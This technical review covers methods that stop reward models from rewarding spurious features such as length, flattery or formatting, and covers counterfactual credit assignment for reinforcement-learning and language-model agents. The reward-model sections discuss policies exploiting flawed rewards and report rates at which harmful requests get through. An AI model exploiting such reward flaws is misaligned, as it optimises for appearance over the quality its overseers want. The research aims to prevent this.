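loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, and the second covers the ties. A tied pair adds least to the loss when Δ is 0. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, it adds 0.69 when Δ is 0 and 1.13 when Δ is 2.

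The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that take both answers as input together. RRM is an earlier method that also augments the data. RewardBench tests chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench repeats its questions with changes that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing.

| | Held-out training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
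| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome improves most on reworded questions, where spurious features predict the labels less reliably. It shows no gain on data like its training set, where those features are still predictive. A successful correction should produce this pattern. Nearly all of Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench comes from the safety and reasoning categories.

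However, these ties only teach the reward model to ignore style in irrelevant answers. A model could satisfy them by checking relevance first and still reward length in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question, with the losing answer rewritten to match the winner's content but not its style. These did best on reWordBench, while ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

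### CausalRM: splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph in which a prompt and answer contain causal factors z_c and non-causal factors z_nc. Both influence the score of an ordinary reward model. The paper's model, CausalRM, is designed to remove the arrow from z_nc to the reward without editing any answers.

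The language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. An encoder compresses h into z_c, with 128 numbers, and z_nc, with 512. The reward is computed from z_c alone. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the preferred answer from z_nc, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The loss is

loss = L_pref + λ₁ K_c + λ₂ K_nc + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. K_c and K_nc limit how much information each part can hold. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, and L_adv is the adversary's error, which the adversary minimises and the encoder maximises.

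It is not clear why this loss should separate causal features from spurious ones. If length helps to predict the labels, the adversary can use it, so the encoder has to remove it from z_nc. The reconstruction term favours keeping length somewhere, and the only other place is z_c, the part that determines the reward. Only the limit on information in z_c works against this. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, but the proof assumes data from several environments with different spurious patterns and a z_c that does not vary with the environment. No term in the loss enforces this invariance. Suitable environments do exist. For example, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that structured formatting appears in over 60% of general chatbot-arena data but under 30% of PRISM, a data set on value-laden topics.

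The test results are better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then to 30% of both in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. In another test, they replaced the correct final answer of a mathematical solution with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, and the ordinary model's in 65%.

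The test of length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of preferred mathematical solutions, while the other models scored longer ones lower. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

The gains on unedited data are modest. Accuracy was 85.6% on unfamiliar mathematical data sets, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model, and 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue, compared with 59.7%.

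### Causal decomposition: rewarding answers that match the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that an answer has two independent causes: the intention behind the prompt and artefacts such as wordiness or flattery. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The features the four answers share should reflect the intention, while the artefacts should average out. The decoder's squared error, s, is low when an answer fits its prompt.

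With subscripts w and l for the preferred and rejected answers, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −Σ log σ((r_w − r_l) + k(s_w − s_l))

Lu and colleagues show that the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus k·s. They find almost no correlation between s and length, so subtracting k·s does not change the average effect of length. The method adds a reward for staying on topic but does not remove any artefact.

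Their rewriting tests are consistent with this interpretation. When the reward model compared a lengthened answer with a shortened version of it, the reported accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% that random choice would give. A penalty unrelated to length would by itself move accuracy toward 50%, because it makes the choice more random. When one of two long answers drifted off topic, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.2%, which is a real improvement.

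For the best-performing k, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. Safety scores fell in both cases. The decoder treats refusals as off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the penalty for the most extreme pairs. They acknowledge that the method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

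### Can a language model edit one attribute at a time?

Crome depends on edits that change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that such edits can change other attributes too. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. When it rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had no effect on it.

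Comparing the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original attribute cancels such side effects if they are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. With this method, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than simple averages suggest, and concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of measurement. The first condition is doubtful for length, since lengthening an answer usually adds content and shortening it removes some. It is also doubtful for vagueness, since the instructions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for undoing a vague rewrite ask for more depth on the most relevant point, which changes the substance as well as the style.

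Crome compares rewrites with originals, so the rewriter's habits don't cancel out within a pair. They partly cancel across pairs, because improved rewrites win and worsened ones lose, which puts the same habits on both sides. How much they cancel depends on how many pairs of each kind survive the filter. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rewrites add noise. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that spurious attributes never depend on causal ones, but they note elsewhere that changing a causal attribute can change a spurious one.

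Deciding which attributes are causal is also difficult. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so length can be part of quality for one prompt and irrelevant for another. The choice of language model matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench. Both scores were still higher than RRM's, so the method does not depend entirely on a strong model.

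### Training a policy on the corrected reward

Of the three methods, only CausalRM has been through full reinforcement learning. These are the shares of mathematical problems that the trained policies solved:

| Reward model | Familiar data sets | Unfamiliar data sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

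With CausalRM, predicted reward and actual accuracy moved together throughout training, whereas accuracy declined to varying degrees with the other reward models. The correction therefore still worked after this amount of optimisation. But GoalRM, which learns representations of the goal without a causal split, achieved most of the same gain. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12%. Two other judges also preferred the CausalRM policy more often, though language-model judges may themselves favour length or a confident tone.

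The other two methods have been tested only with best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. This tests the reward model less severely than reinforcement learning does, because the policy never learns to exploit the reward. With eight answers, Lu and colleagues' method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and shortened the average answer from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. With 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%.

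Srivastava and colleagues also measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary reward model | Crome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Crome's advantage grows with the number of answers it chooses from, but so does its failure rate. Choosing from 32 answers with the corrected reward let more harmful requests through than choosing from two with the uncorrected reward.

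## Counterfactual estimates: another action under the same chance events

The corrections so far have dealt with rewards that are wrong on average. Chance events, however, make rewards noisy without biasing them. An agent can learn faster if it compares each outcome with a counterfactual one, in which it took a different action under the same chance events.

### Why sharing the noise isolates the action

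Anna's two scores, 3 at home and 5 with a visit to the doctor, differ only by the effect of the visit, because they share the same luck. A comparison with somebody else who was ill and did visit would also include the difference between the two people's luck. For any two outcomes,

Var(Y_a' − Y_a) = Var(Y_a') + Var(Y_a) − 2 Cov(Y_a', Y_a)

The chance term N is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, so each score has a variance of 2/3. Scores for two different people have zero covariance, so their difference has a variance of 4/3. When both scores share one value of N, their covariance is 2/3, so their difference has zero variance. Statisticians call sharing random values in this way common random numbers.

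An ordinary baseline cannot remove luck in this way, because it depends only on what the agent knew before acting. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a football match. Alice plays badly alongside children she has never met, but her team wins because one of them, Megan, is very good. A win is worth 1 and a defeat −1. Before the match, Alice could only assume an even chance of winning, so her baseline is 0 and the update reinforces all her mistakes. Once she has seen Megan play, she can raise the baseline to nearly 1, which brings the update close to zero.

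The baseline can use this later information because nothing Alice did made Megan a good player. In general, a baseline may include anything that happens after the action, as long as it is independent of the action given the state. The final score does not qualify because it depends on the action. If the baseline included it, the baseline would equal the return in every match, and Alice would learn nothing.

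### From team rewards to hindsight

The first methods of this kind were for teams. In 2002 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards, which subtract from the team's reward what it would have been if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted as before. The others' choices are chance events for that agent, and the subtraction removes most of their effect. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built on this in 2018 with COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). During training, a network with information about the whole team estimates the return for each action an agent could have taken. The agent's baseline is the average of these estimates, weighted by the probability its policy gives each action.

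Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, applied the idea to chance events in general. Their algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, follows the same three steps as the calculation for Anna. It draws noise values that fit a recorded episode, replaces the old policy with a new one, and simulates the episode again with the same noise. The average return of the reruns estimates how good the new policy is, and the reruns can also serve as training data. The designer has to supply the equations, since the algorithm infers only the noise.

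Many sets of equations can give the same probabilities, so the designer also has to choose among them. For discrete outcomes, such as recovery or no recovery, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model in 2019. It draws a random number for each possible outcome from the standard Gumbel distribution, adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome with the highest total. A different action changes the probabilities but leaves the random numbers unchanged.

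In this model, when there are only two outcomes, an action that makes recovery more likely never turns a recovery into a failure. Using the model for the clinic's untreated mild patient who did not recover therefore means assuming that treatment harms nobody, and the answer under that assumption is 2/3.

Mesnard and colleagues train a network instead of using equations. The network summarises each episode in a statistic Φ that helps to predict the return G but not the action. A second network predicts the action from the state and Φ, and the first is penalised if Φ improves that prediction. The baseline is V(s, Φ), the average return given the state and Φ. If Φ is independent of the action in each state, the policy update stays unbiased, and the variance of G − V(s, Φ) is no higher than that of G − V(s).

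They tested the method on a task called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing at the time, then collect apples, and finally open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the harder version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 each, so together they are worth far more than the key. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the agent with the hindsight baseline learned to open it much sooner.

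The method's weak point is that Φ must be independent of the action. When Mesnard and colleagues reduced the penalty in a bandit test, information about the action leaked into the baseline and performance fell sharply. Even with the full penalty, the method did worse when there was hardly any noise, because it attributed some of the action's effect to chance.

### Editing an episode instead of imagining a new one

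*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce the counterfactual episodes themselves. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, p(s' | s, a). The paper's counterfactual world model also receives a real transition o (a state, an action and the state that followed) and predicts p(s' | s, a, o). The paper compares the ordinary model to a program that generates pictures and the counterfactual model to one that edits them. In a game where obstacles appear at random, an ordinary model has to generate the next obstacle, whereas a counterfactual model can copy it from the real episode and predict only what a jump would have changed.

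Training is simple if a simulator can repeat a step with the same random numbers. The researchers run each step twice with different actions and train the model to predict either result from the other. Suppose there are N such pairs and a finite set Ω of candidate models that includes the correct one. The expected error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at most (1 + log |Ω|)/N, however complex the environment's randomness is. An ordinary world model must also learn the distribution of that randomness, and Kim and colleagues prove that its worst-case error is larger when the randomness is complex enough.

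In most real environments, the same moment never occurs twice. For these environments, Kim and colleagues start with an ordinary diffusion model, which uses the recent frames and the action to turn random noise into the next frame in small steps. They run a deterministic version of these steps backwards from the real next frame to find the noise that would have produced it, then run the steps forwards from the same noise with a different action. Errors in the model's estimate of how often each chance event occurs don't spoil the result, because the noise is recovered from a real frame rather than drawn from the model's own distribution.

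### Counterfactual returns as baselines

The learning algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back or RLB, takes a state from a real episode and generates m − 1 alternative continuations. In each of them the agent draws new actions from its policy, while the chance events follow the real episode. Every trajectory then gets the average return of the others as its baseline:

gradient estimate = (1/m) Σ (G_j − b_j) ∇ log π(a_j | s)

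where b_j is the average of all the returns except G_j, and the sum runs over the m trajectories. If four returns are 12, 10, 11 and 11, the first trajectory has a baseline of 10.7 and a weight of +1.3. The second has a baseline of 11.3 and a weight of −1.3, and the other two have weights of zero. If a stroke of luck had added 100 points to the episode whatever the agent did, all four returns would be 100 higher and the weights would be the same. An older method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the same formula with independent continuations, so luck in one of them changes all the weights.

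Multiplying out the formula shows why the estimate is right on average. Some terms pair a trajectory's return with its own action, G_j ∇ log π(a_j | s). Each trajectory by itself is a fair sample of what happens under the policy, so these terms average to the true gradient. The remaining terms pair one trajectory's return with another's action. That return depends on the shared chance events and its own trajectory's actions, but not on the random choice of the other action, so these terms average to zero.

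Neither step depends on which outcome of one action goes with which outcome of another. RLB is therefore unbiased with any structural causal model that is consistent with the environment, meaning that the model gives every action the right outcome probabilities. Choosing the wrong consistent model makes learning noisier but doesn't change what the agent learns on average. In the rival model of Anna's health, for example, visitors' scores contain −N instead of +N, so the effect of a visit on an ill person is 4, 2 or 0 points, depending on the week, instead of always 2. The average effect is still 2, but the variance of the difference rises from 0 to 8/3, twice the variance for two unrelated people.

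Kim and colleagues checked this on RiverSwim, a small benchmark where an agent swims against a current to reach a large reward. They shared the noise between actions in four ways, including a Gumbel-max model. The average gradient pointed in almost exactly the right direction each time, with a cosine similarity above 0.998. Sharing the noise roughly halved the variance close to the best policy, whichever causal model they used, but made no consistent difference under a policy that chose actions at random.

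A learned model gives every action slightly wrong probabilities, which biases the gradient. Let η be the average absolute error in the model's predicted return for a continuation, and let z_max be the largest possible size of ∇ log π. The bias is then at most z_max × η. With paired training, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training pairs, so four times as many pairs halve it. This holds only if the pairs cover the situations that the policy being trained will reach.

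### When luck has to outweigh interaction

Sharing the noise reduces the variance only if chance affects all actions in much the same way. Write G(a, u) for the return when the agent's choices are a and the chance events are u, and V(u) for its average over the choices the policy might make. The standard deviation of V(u), σ_luck, measures luck that no action is responsible for. The difference G(a, u) − V(u) is how much better a is than average under those chance events. Its standard deviation over u, for whichever choices make it largest, is σ_inter, the interaction between action and noise. With exact counterfactuals, RLB is certain to have no more variance than RLOO if

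σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

With four trajectories, luck must be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

Kim and colleagues also construct a case where their method does harm. The return is λw + au, where the action a and the chance events w and u are each −1 or +1. The value of w is pure luck, while u determines which action is better. All trajectories in a group share one value of u, so the whole group reinforces an action that may be the worse one in the next group. Independent continuations would average over several values of u.

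In theory, the RLB and RLOO gradients have equal variance at λ = 1.58 for groups of four, and results were consistent with this in a test where one action was slightly better on average. RLB's gradient had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO's with no luck (λ = 0) and 0.35 times at λ = 3. The shared value of u also limits the benefit of larger groups. In another test with a fixed number of trajectories, RLB's variance was lowest with groups of four to eight, while RLOO's kept falling as groups grew.

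### Tests on bandits and the Dinosaur game

The main bandit test adapts one from Mesnard and colleagues. The agent sees a number c between −10 and 10 and chooses a number a from the same range. Chance adds u, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward is σ² − (c − a − u)². The best choice is a = c, which earns zero on average. The table shows the variance of the gradient estimate for a policy that chooses at random, and the size of its bias as a multiple of the true gradient:

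| Method | Variance, σ = 0.1 | Variance, σ = 60 | Relative bias, σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with ordinary baseline | 95.4 | 301,304 | none |
| Learned hindsight baseline (Mesnard and colleagues) | 36.8 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| RLOO, true simulator | 70.6 | 268,276 | none |
| RLOO, learned world model | 70.5 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| RLB, true counterfactuals | 70.6 | 5,989 | none |
| RLB, learned counterfactual model | 70.6 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

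RLB and RLOO are equivalent when there is almost no noise, but RLB has about one forty-fifth of RLOO's variance when there is a lot. After 10 million interactions at σ = 60, policies trained with true counterfactuals earned −25 on average, compared with −57 for those trained with RLOO.

This bandit suits the method unusually well. The observed outcome is a + u, so the counterfactual model only has to add the difference between the two actions, however large σ is. In a second, harder test, up to 60 agents shared one reward, and each had to learn while the others' choices acted as noise. RLB with true counterfactuals did worse than the hindsight baseline for the same number of interactions, because it needed three extra simulations per agent at every step. Learned counterfactual models made those simulations unnecessary, and RLB then did better than the hindsight baseline, difference rewards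 and COMA.

The Dinosaur game tests the diffusion method. It is based on the game built into the Chrome browser, in which a dinosaur has to jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles that arrive at random. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 1,000 recorded episodes and then trained policies partly on its output. The figures are averages over fifteen training runs, with standard deviations:

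| Method | Obstacles hit | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, true simulator | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLB, true simulator | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO, ordinary world model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| RLB, counterfactual world model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The average collision rate fell from 7.89% to 3.77% with the counterfactual model, but the typical run may have improved very little. The standard deviation around the 7.89% average is 14 points, which is possible only if a few runs went very badly. For example, one run with a rate of 59% and fourteen with 4.2% would produce roughly these figures. The main benefit may therefore be that training fails less often. The two averages also differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

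PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that uses no counterfactuals, hit 3.27% of obstacles with a standard deviation of 0.86. It also matched RLB on a simplified version of Key-to-Door, where both succeeded about 98% of the time. RLB did outperform PPO on a task that interleaved several problems with delayed rewards, where it succeeded in 99.99% of episodes with a learned model. In the Dinosaur game, RLB's advantage is that only one trajectory in four has to come from the real game, but it takes more computing time. A hundred updates took 75 minutes with the counterfactual model, 59 with the ordinary world model and 7 to 8 with the simulator.

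The researchers also checked for the kind of leak that affected the learned hindsight baseline. A small classifier could identify the agent's action from the recovered noise 98% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. If the inversion were exact, the noise would contain no trace of that action. The leak did not seem to reach the counterfactual frames, since a classifier given those frames identified the original action no better than one given only the previous frame and the new action. The squared bias, measured directly, was below 2% of the squared error of a single batch.

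### Why records cannot settle a single counterfactual

RLB works with any consistent causal model, but someone who wants to know what would have happened in one particular episode needs the right one. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that records of single outcomes cannot reveal which one that is. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the outcome of action a be Y(a) = U. Here are two possible rules for another action a':

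Y(a') = U

Y(a') = 1 − U

Under both rules, the outcome of a' is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every record and randomised trial would look the same under either rule, because nobody ever sees both outcomes for one value of U. But if a led to 0.9, the first rule implies that a' would have led to 0.9, and the second implies 0.1. Someone who finds the rules equally plausible can do no better than guess 0.5, which they would also have guessed without seeing the outcome of a.

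A more powerful model does not help. Suppose a generative model turns noise U into an outcome for each action and fits the records perfectly. We can relabel the noise for one action only, for example by replacing U with 1 − U, without changing any of the model's predictions. But this changes its counterfactuals, because they depend on how the noise values for one action are matched to those for the other. The same is true of the inverted diffusion model, so its edited frames may look convincing and still differ from what would have happened.

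A simulator or paired experiments show the outcomes of both actions under the same chance events. Without either, one has to assume how the two outcomes are related, for example that a patient who does better than most without treatment would also do better than most with it.

### Observed outcome plus predicted difference

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* derives an approximate answer from mechanics. Its main example is a boat that chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. Let μ(s, a) be the average next state that an ordinary world model predicts. After taking a and observing s', the estimate for another action is

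ŝ'(a') = s' + μ(s, a') − μ(s, a)

Suppose the model predicts that heading north takes the boat 10 metres north and heading east takes it 10 metres east. The boat heads north and ends up 9 metres north and 3 metres east of where it started. The current must have pushed it 3 metres east and 1 metre south, so if it had headed east, it would have ended up 13 metres east and 1 metre south. The rule adds the residual, the gap between what happened and what the model predicted, to the prediction for the other action. Doubly robust estimation, which combines models with observed rewards, adds a residual to a prediction in a similar way.

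The rule is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount whatever the action is, and no other rule is exact in every such case. Otherwise the expected squared error, with a perfect world model, equals the variance of the action's effect across disturbances:

E‖ŝ'(a') − Y(a')‖² = Var(Y(a') − Y(a))

This variance is small over short times if the action and the disturbance are separate forces. In a step of length h, the propeller and the current each move the boat by an amount proportional to h, and the two movements add together. They affect each other only because the propeller moves the boat into water with a slightly different current. That difference is proportional to h and acts for a time h, so its effect is proportional to h².

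The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 2Ch² plus any error in the difference that the world model predicts, where C bounds the size of these second-order effects. The movement caused by the disturbance is proportional to h, so the unexplained share of its variance shrinks as h², and halving the step cuts that share to about a quarter. No method that uses only unpaired records and the observed outcome can improve on this rate in the worst case.

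A useful summary is the interaction ratio,

ρ = Var(Y(a') − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a'))

If ρ is below 1, the rule is more accurate than the best prediction that ignores the outcome. In the example with U, both actions have an average outcome of 0.5, so the rule predicts that a' would have led to the same outcome as a. This prediction is always correct if Y(a') = U, which gives ρ = 0. If Y(a') = 1 − U, then ρ = 4, meaning the rule's squared error is four times that of the best prediction that ignores the outcome.

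### Where the residual rule works and fails

The researchers tested the rule on images from simulators with hidden disturbances, such as a miscalibrated servo. An existing image encoder, which they did not retrain, turned each image into a list of numbers. They trained a world model on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator to predict the next list. The simulators could replay each event with another action, so the researchers could score each method against the true counterfactuals. The table gives the share of the variance in the true counterfactuals that each method explained in four simulators: a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid.

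| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Copying the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| World model without the outcome | 38–46% |
| True simulator without the outcome | 49–51% |
| World model with the residual rule | 86–96% |

The world model is the same with and without the rule, so the improvement comes from information about the disturbance. Even a predictor that knew the simulator's equations and full state could not match the rule without seeing the outcome. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the rule reached 71–74% with the same amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much. These figures come from applying the rule to physical quantities, such as joint angles, which a second network trained on labelled data estimates from the encoded images. Without labels, the rule explained 73–94% in the first four simulators.

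The researchers also had a planner look back at an event and choose the action that would have reached a given goal. With the residual rule, it succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that used the true simulator but not the outcome. Looking back helps with later actions only if the disturbance persists. When each step brought a new disturbance, the rule changed success over three steps by between −4 and +6 percentage points. When there was no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points, because the residual then contained only the model's errors.

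The rule fails when a small change in the action has an abrupt effect. In a task where a robot pushes a block, a disturbance may determine whether the robot touches the block. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the rule explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's velocity, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%. A negative figure means the rule did worse than always guessing the mean.

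The rule also fails when the disturbance scales the command, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the requested force. The missing force then depends on how much force the agent requested, so a residual from a gentle command is wrong for a strong one. In the robot hand, a fault of this kind gave an interaction ratio of about 2. The world model explained between −13% and −12% of the variance with the rule and 41–42% without it. Shorter steps do not help, because the interaction is proportional to h, not h².

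The ratio also depends on the choice of quantities. For the underwater vehicle, the sine of its pitch angle gave a ratio of 0 and the cosine gave 1.67, although the physics was the same. Raw pixels gave 2.13 in the boat example, because adding and subtracting whole images leaves a ghost of the boat in one place and a blur in another. Ordinary records can reveal some of these problems. If outcomes vary more after strong commands than after gentle ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But no such check can show that the interaction is small, because both rules for U would pass it.

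### Why an average gradient needs less than a single counterfactual

The two papers use the name "counterfactual world model" for different models. One trains good policies on counterfactuals that, according to the other, nobody can verify from records. The example with U shows how they can both be right. Suppose the outcome is the agent's return, and the agent receives 0.9 for action a. Under the first rule, a' would also have earned 0.9, so the choice made no difference. Under the second, a' would have earned 0.1, so a was better by 0.8. But under the second rule the agent will just as often receive 0.1 for a and conclude that a was worse by 0.8. Over many episodes, both rules lead it to the correct conclusion that the two actions are equally good.

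The variance of the difference is 0 under the first rule and 1/3 under the second, compared with 1/6 for two independent episodes. A policy gradient depends only on the average return of each action, which the pairing of outcomes does not change. The pairing does matter to an engineer asking whether a particular crash was avoidable, or to a doctor asking whether a visit would have helped Anna that week. Kim and colleagues need a simulator or a fitted model that gets the averages right. The engineer and the doctor also need a reason to believe that the action and the disturbance barely interact, or some other assumption about the pairing.

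If the world model's averages are correct, the residual rule's errors average to zero, even for the worn motor, although the rule can still be wrong about single events. An agent could therefore compute baselines by applying the rule to the return itself. Applying it to a state and then calculating the reward would be riskier, because errors in the state that average to zero can still bias a reward that is not proportional to the state.

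Neither method corrects confounding. Kim and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the agent's choices and new at every step, and they leave persistent hidden factors to future work. The residual rule requires that the recorded actions depended only on the world model's inputs and random exploration. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it would violate this requirement, as would the clinic's doctors. A model fitted to the doctors' records would wrongly predict that treatment does harm, and the residual rule would carry that error into every patient's counterfactual.

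## Counterfactual credit in training language-model agents

A language-model agent may search, run code and call other tools for dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Often the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward gives little information about which turns earned it, although it is not confounded, because the agent learns from its own actions.

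### How group-based training spreads the reward

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Every token in an episode gets the same advantage A. When two of five attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every token in a successful attempt gets +1.22 and every token in a failed one gets −0.82. If a failed attempt found the right document and then misread a date, GRPO discourages the search as strongly as the misreading. It also reinforces any pointless searches in the successful attempts. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the example of the filler phrase "Let me think", which gets the same update as the calculation 23 + 45 = 68.

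Over enough episodes these mistakes cancel out, because good searches occur more often in successful attempts. But the updates are noisy, and the baseline makes this worse. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group average used as the baseline reflects the agent's chances at the start of the episode, not at the current turn. Suppose the agent has found the right document and now has an 80% chance of success. A careless step that lowers this to 70% still earns positive credit on average, because 70% is above the group's 40% success rate.

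Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured how often GRPO misassigns credit in a search agent. They estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 reruns for each. Among decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time.

To assign credit more accurately, a training method must estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at one turn. Methods from 2026 get this estimate from a rerun, a learned outcome model or the language model's own prediction.

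### Rerunning the task from one turn

Software tasks suit reruns because a program can save a sandbox, including its files and tests, and restore it later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this in a method called CRR. After each episode, CRR picks up to four turns, favouring those where the model was uncertain and the action changed something, such as a file. It restores the sandbox at each of these turns, has the model choose a different action and lets it continue to the end. The credit for the original action is

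credit = R(original episode) − R(rerun)

This replaces the GRPO advantage at that turn, while the other turns keep theirs.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7% after training with CRR and 36.4% after training with GRPO on the same number of episodes. The reruns increased computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but this does not explain the gain, because GRPO reached only 36.7% when it trained for as long on the same machine. In a smaller test, CRR scored 36.2% and GRPO 33.4%, but CRR's score fell to 33.2% when rerunning took four times as much computing.

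Reruns might also help just by finding better solutions to imitate. To test this, Li and colleagues used the same reruns to replace episodes with more successful ones, then applied ordinary GRPO. This scored 34.4%, closer to GRPO without reruns (33.3%) than to CRR (36.2%).

Zhang explains when a rerun measures a causal effect. Both actions must start from the same complete state, including anything the agent cannot see, and the same policy, time limit and grader must apply afterwards. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to the chosen alternatives.

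Text logs alone may not reveal even the sign of an effect. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded episode succeeds. The logs would be the same whether action 0 would have failed whenever the agent took action 1, which makes action 1 better by 1/2 on average, or action 1 would have failed whenever the agent took action 0, which makes action 1 worse by 1/2.

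CRR restores the state, but its credit is not quite the advantage because the alternative must differ from the original action. If CRR drew alternatives with the policy's own probabilities, the average credit would be A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)). An action the policy takes 80% of the time would then get five times its advantage. CRR also chooses the turns after seeing the whole episode, which gives some kinds of action more weight in training. Li and colleagues therefore claim an unbiased comparison only for a turn fixed in advance.

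A team of language models that communicate only through a shared transcript is easier to rerun, because the transcript is the complete state. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which tries several alternatives to one message, lets the rest of the team finish after each, and compares the results. With four reruns per alternative in a two-agent team, C3's ranking of messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 reruns. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the limit. A critic, which is a network trained to predict the reward, reached only 0.29. C3's guarantee no longer holds if the outcome also depends on something the transcript cannot restore, such as a live database.

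In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) remove an agent instead of changing its message. Their method, CCPO, credits the agent with the difference between the team's results with and without it. They tested two-agent teams on mathematics, and the gains varied across models and data sets. Chen and colleagues show that this measures the value of the agent's presence, not of its message, because the other agents receive unusual input when it is removed. The resulting error is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it cancels out of a policy gradient on average, as a baseline does. However, it makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

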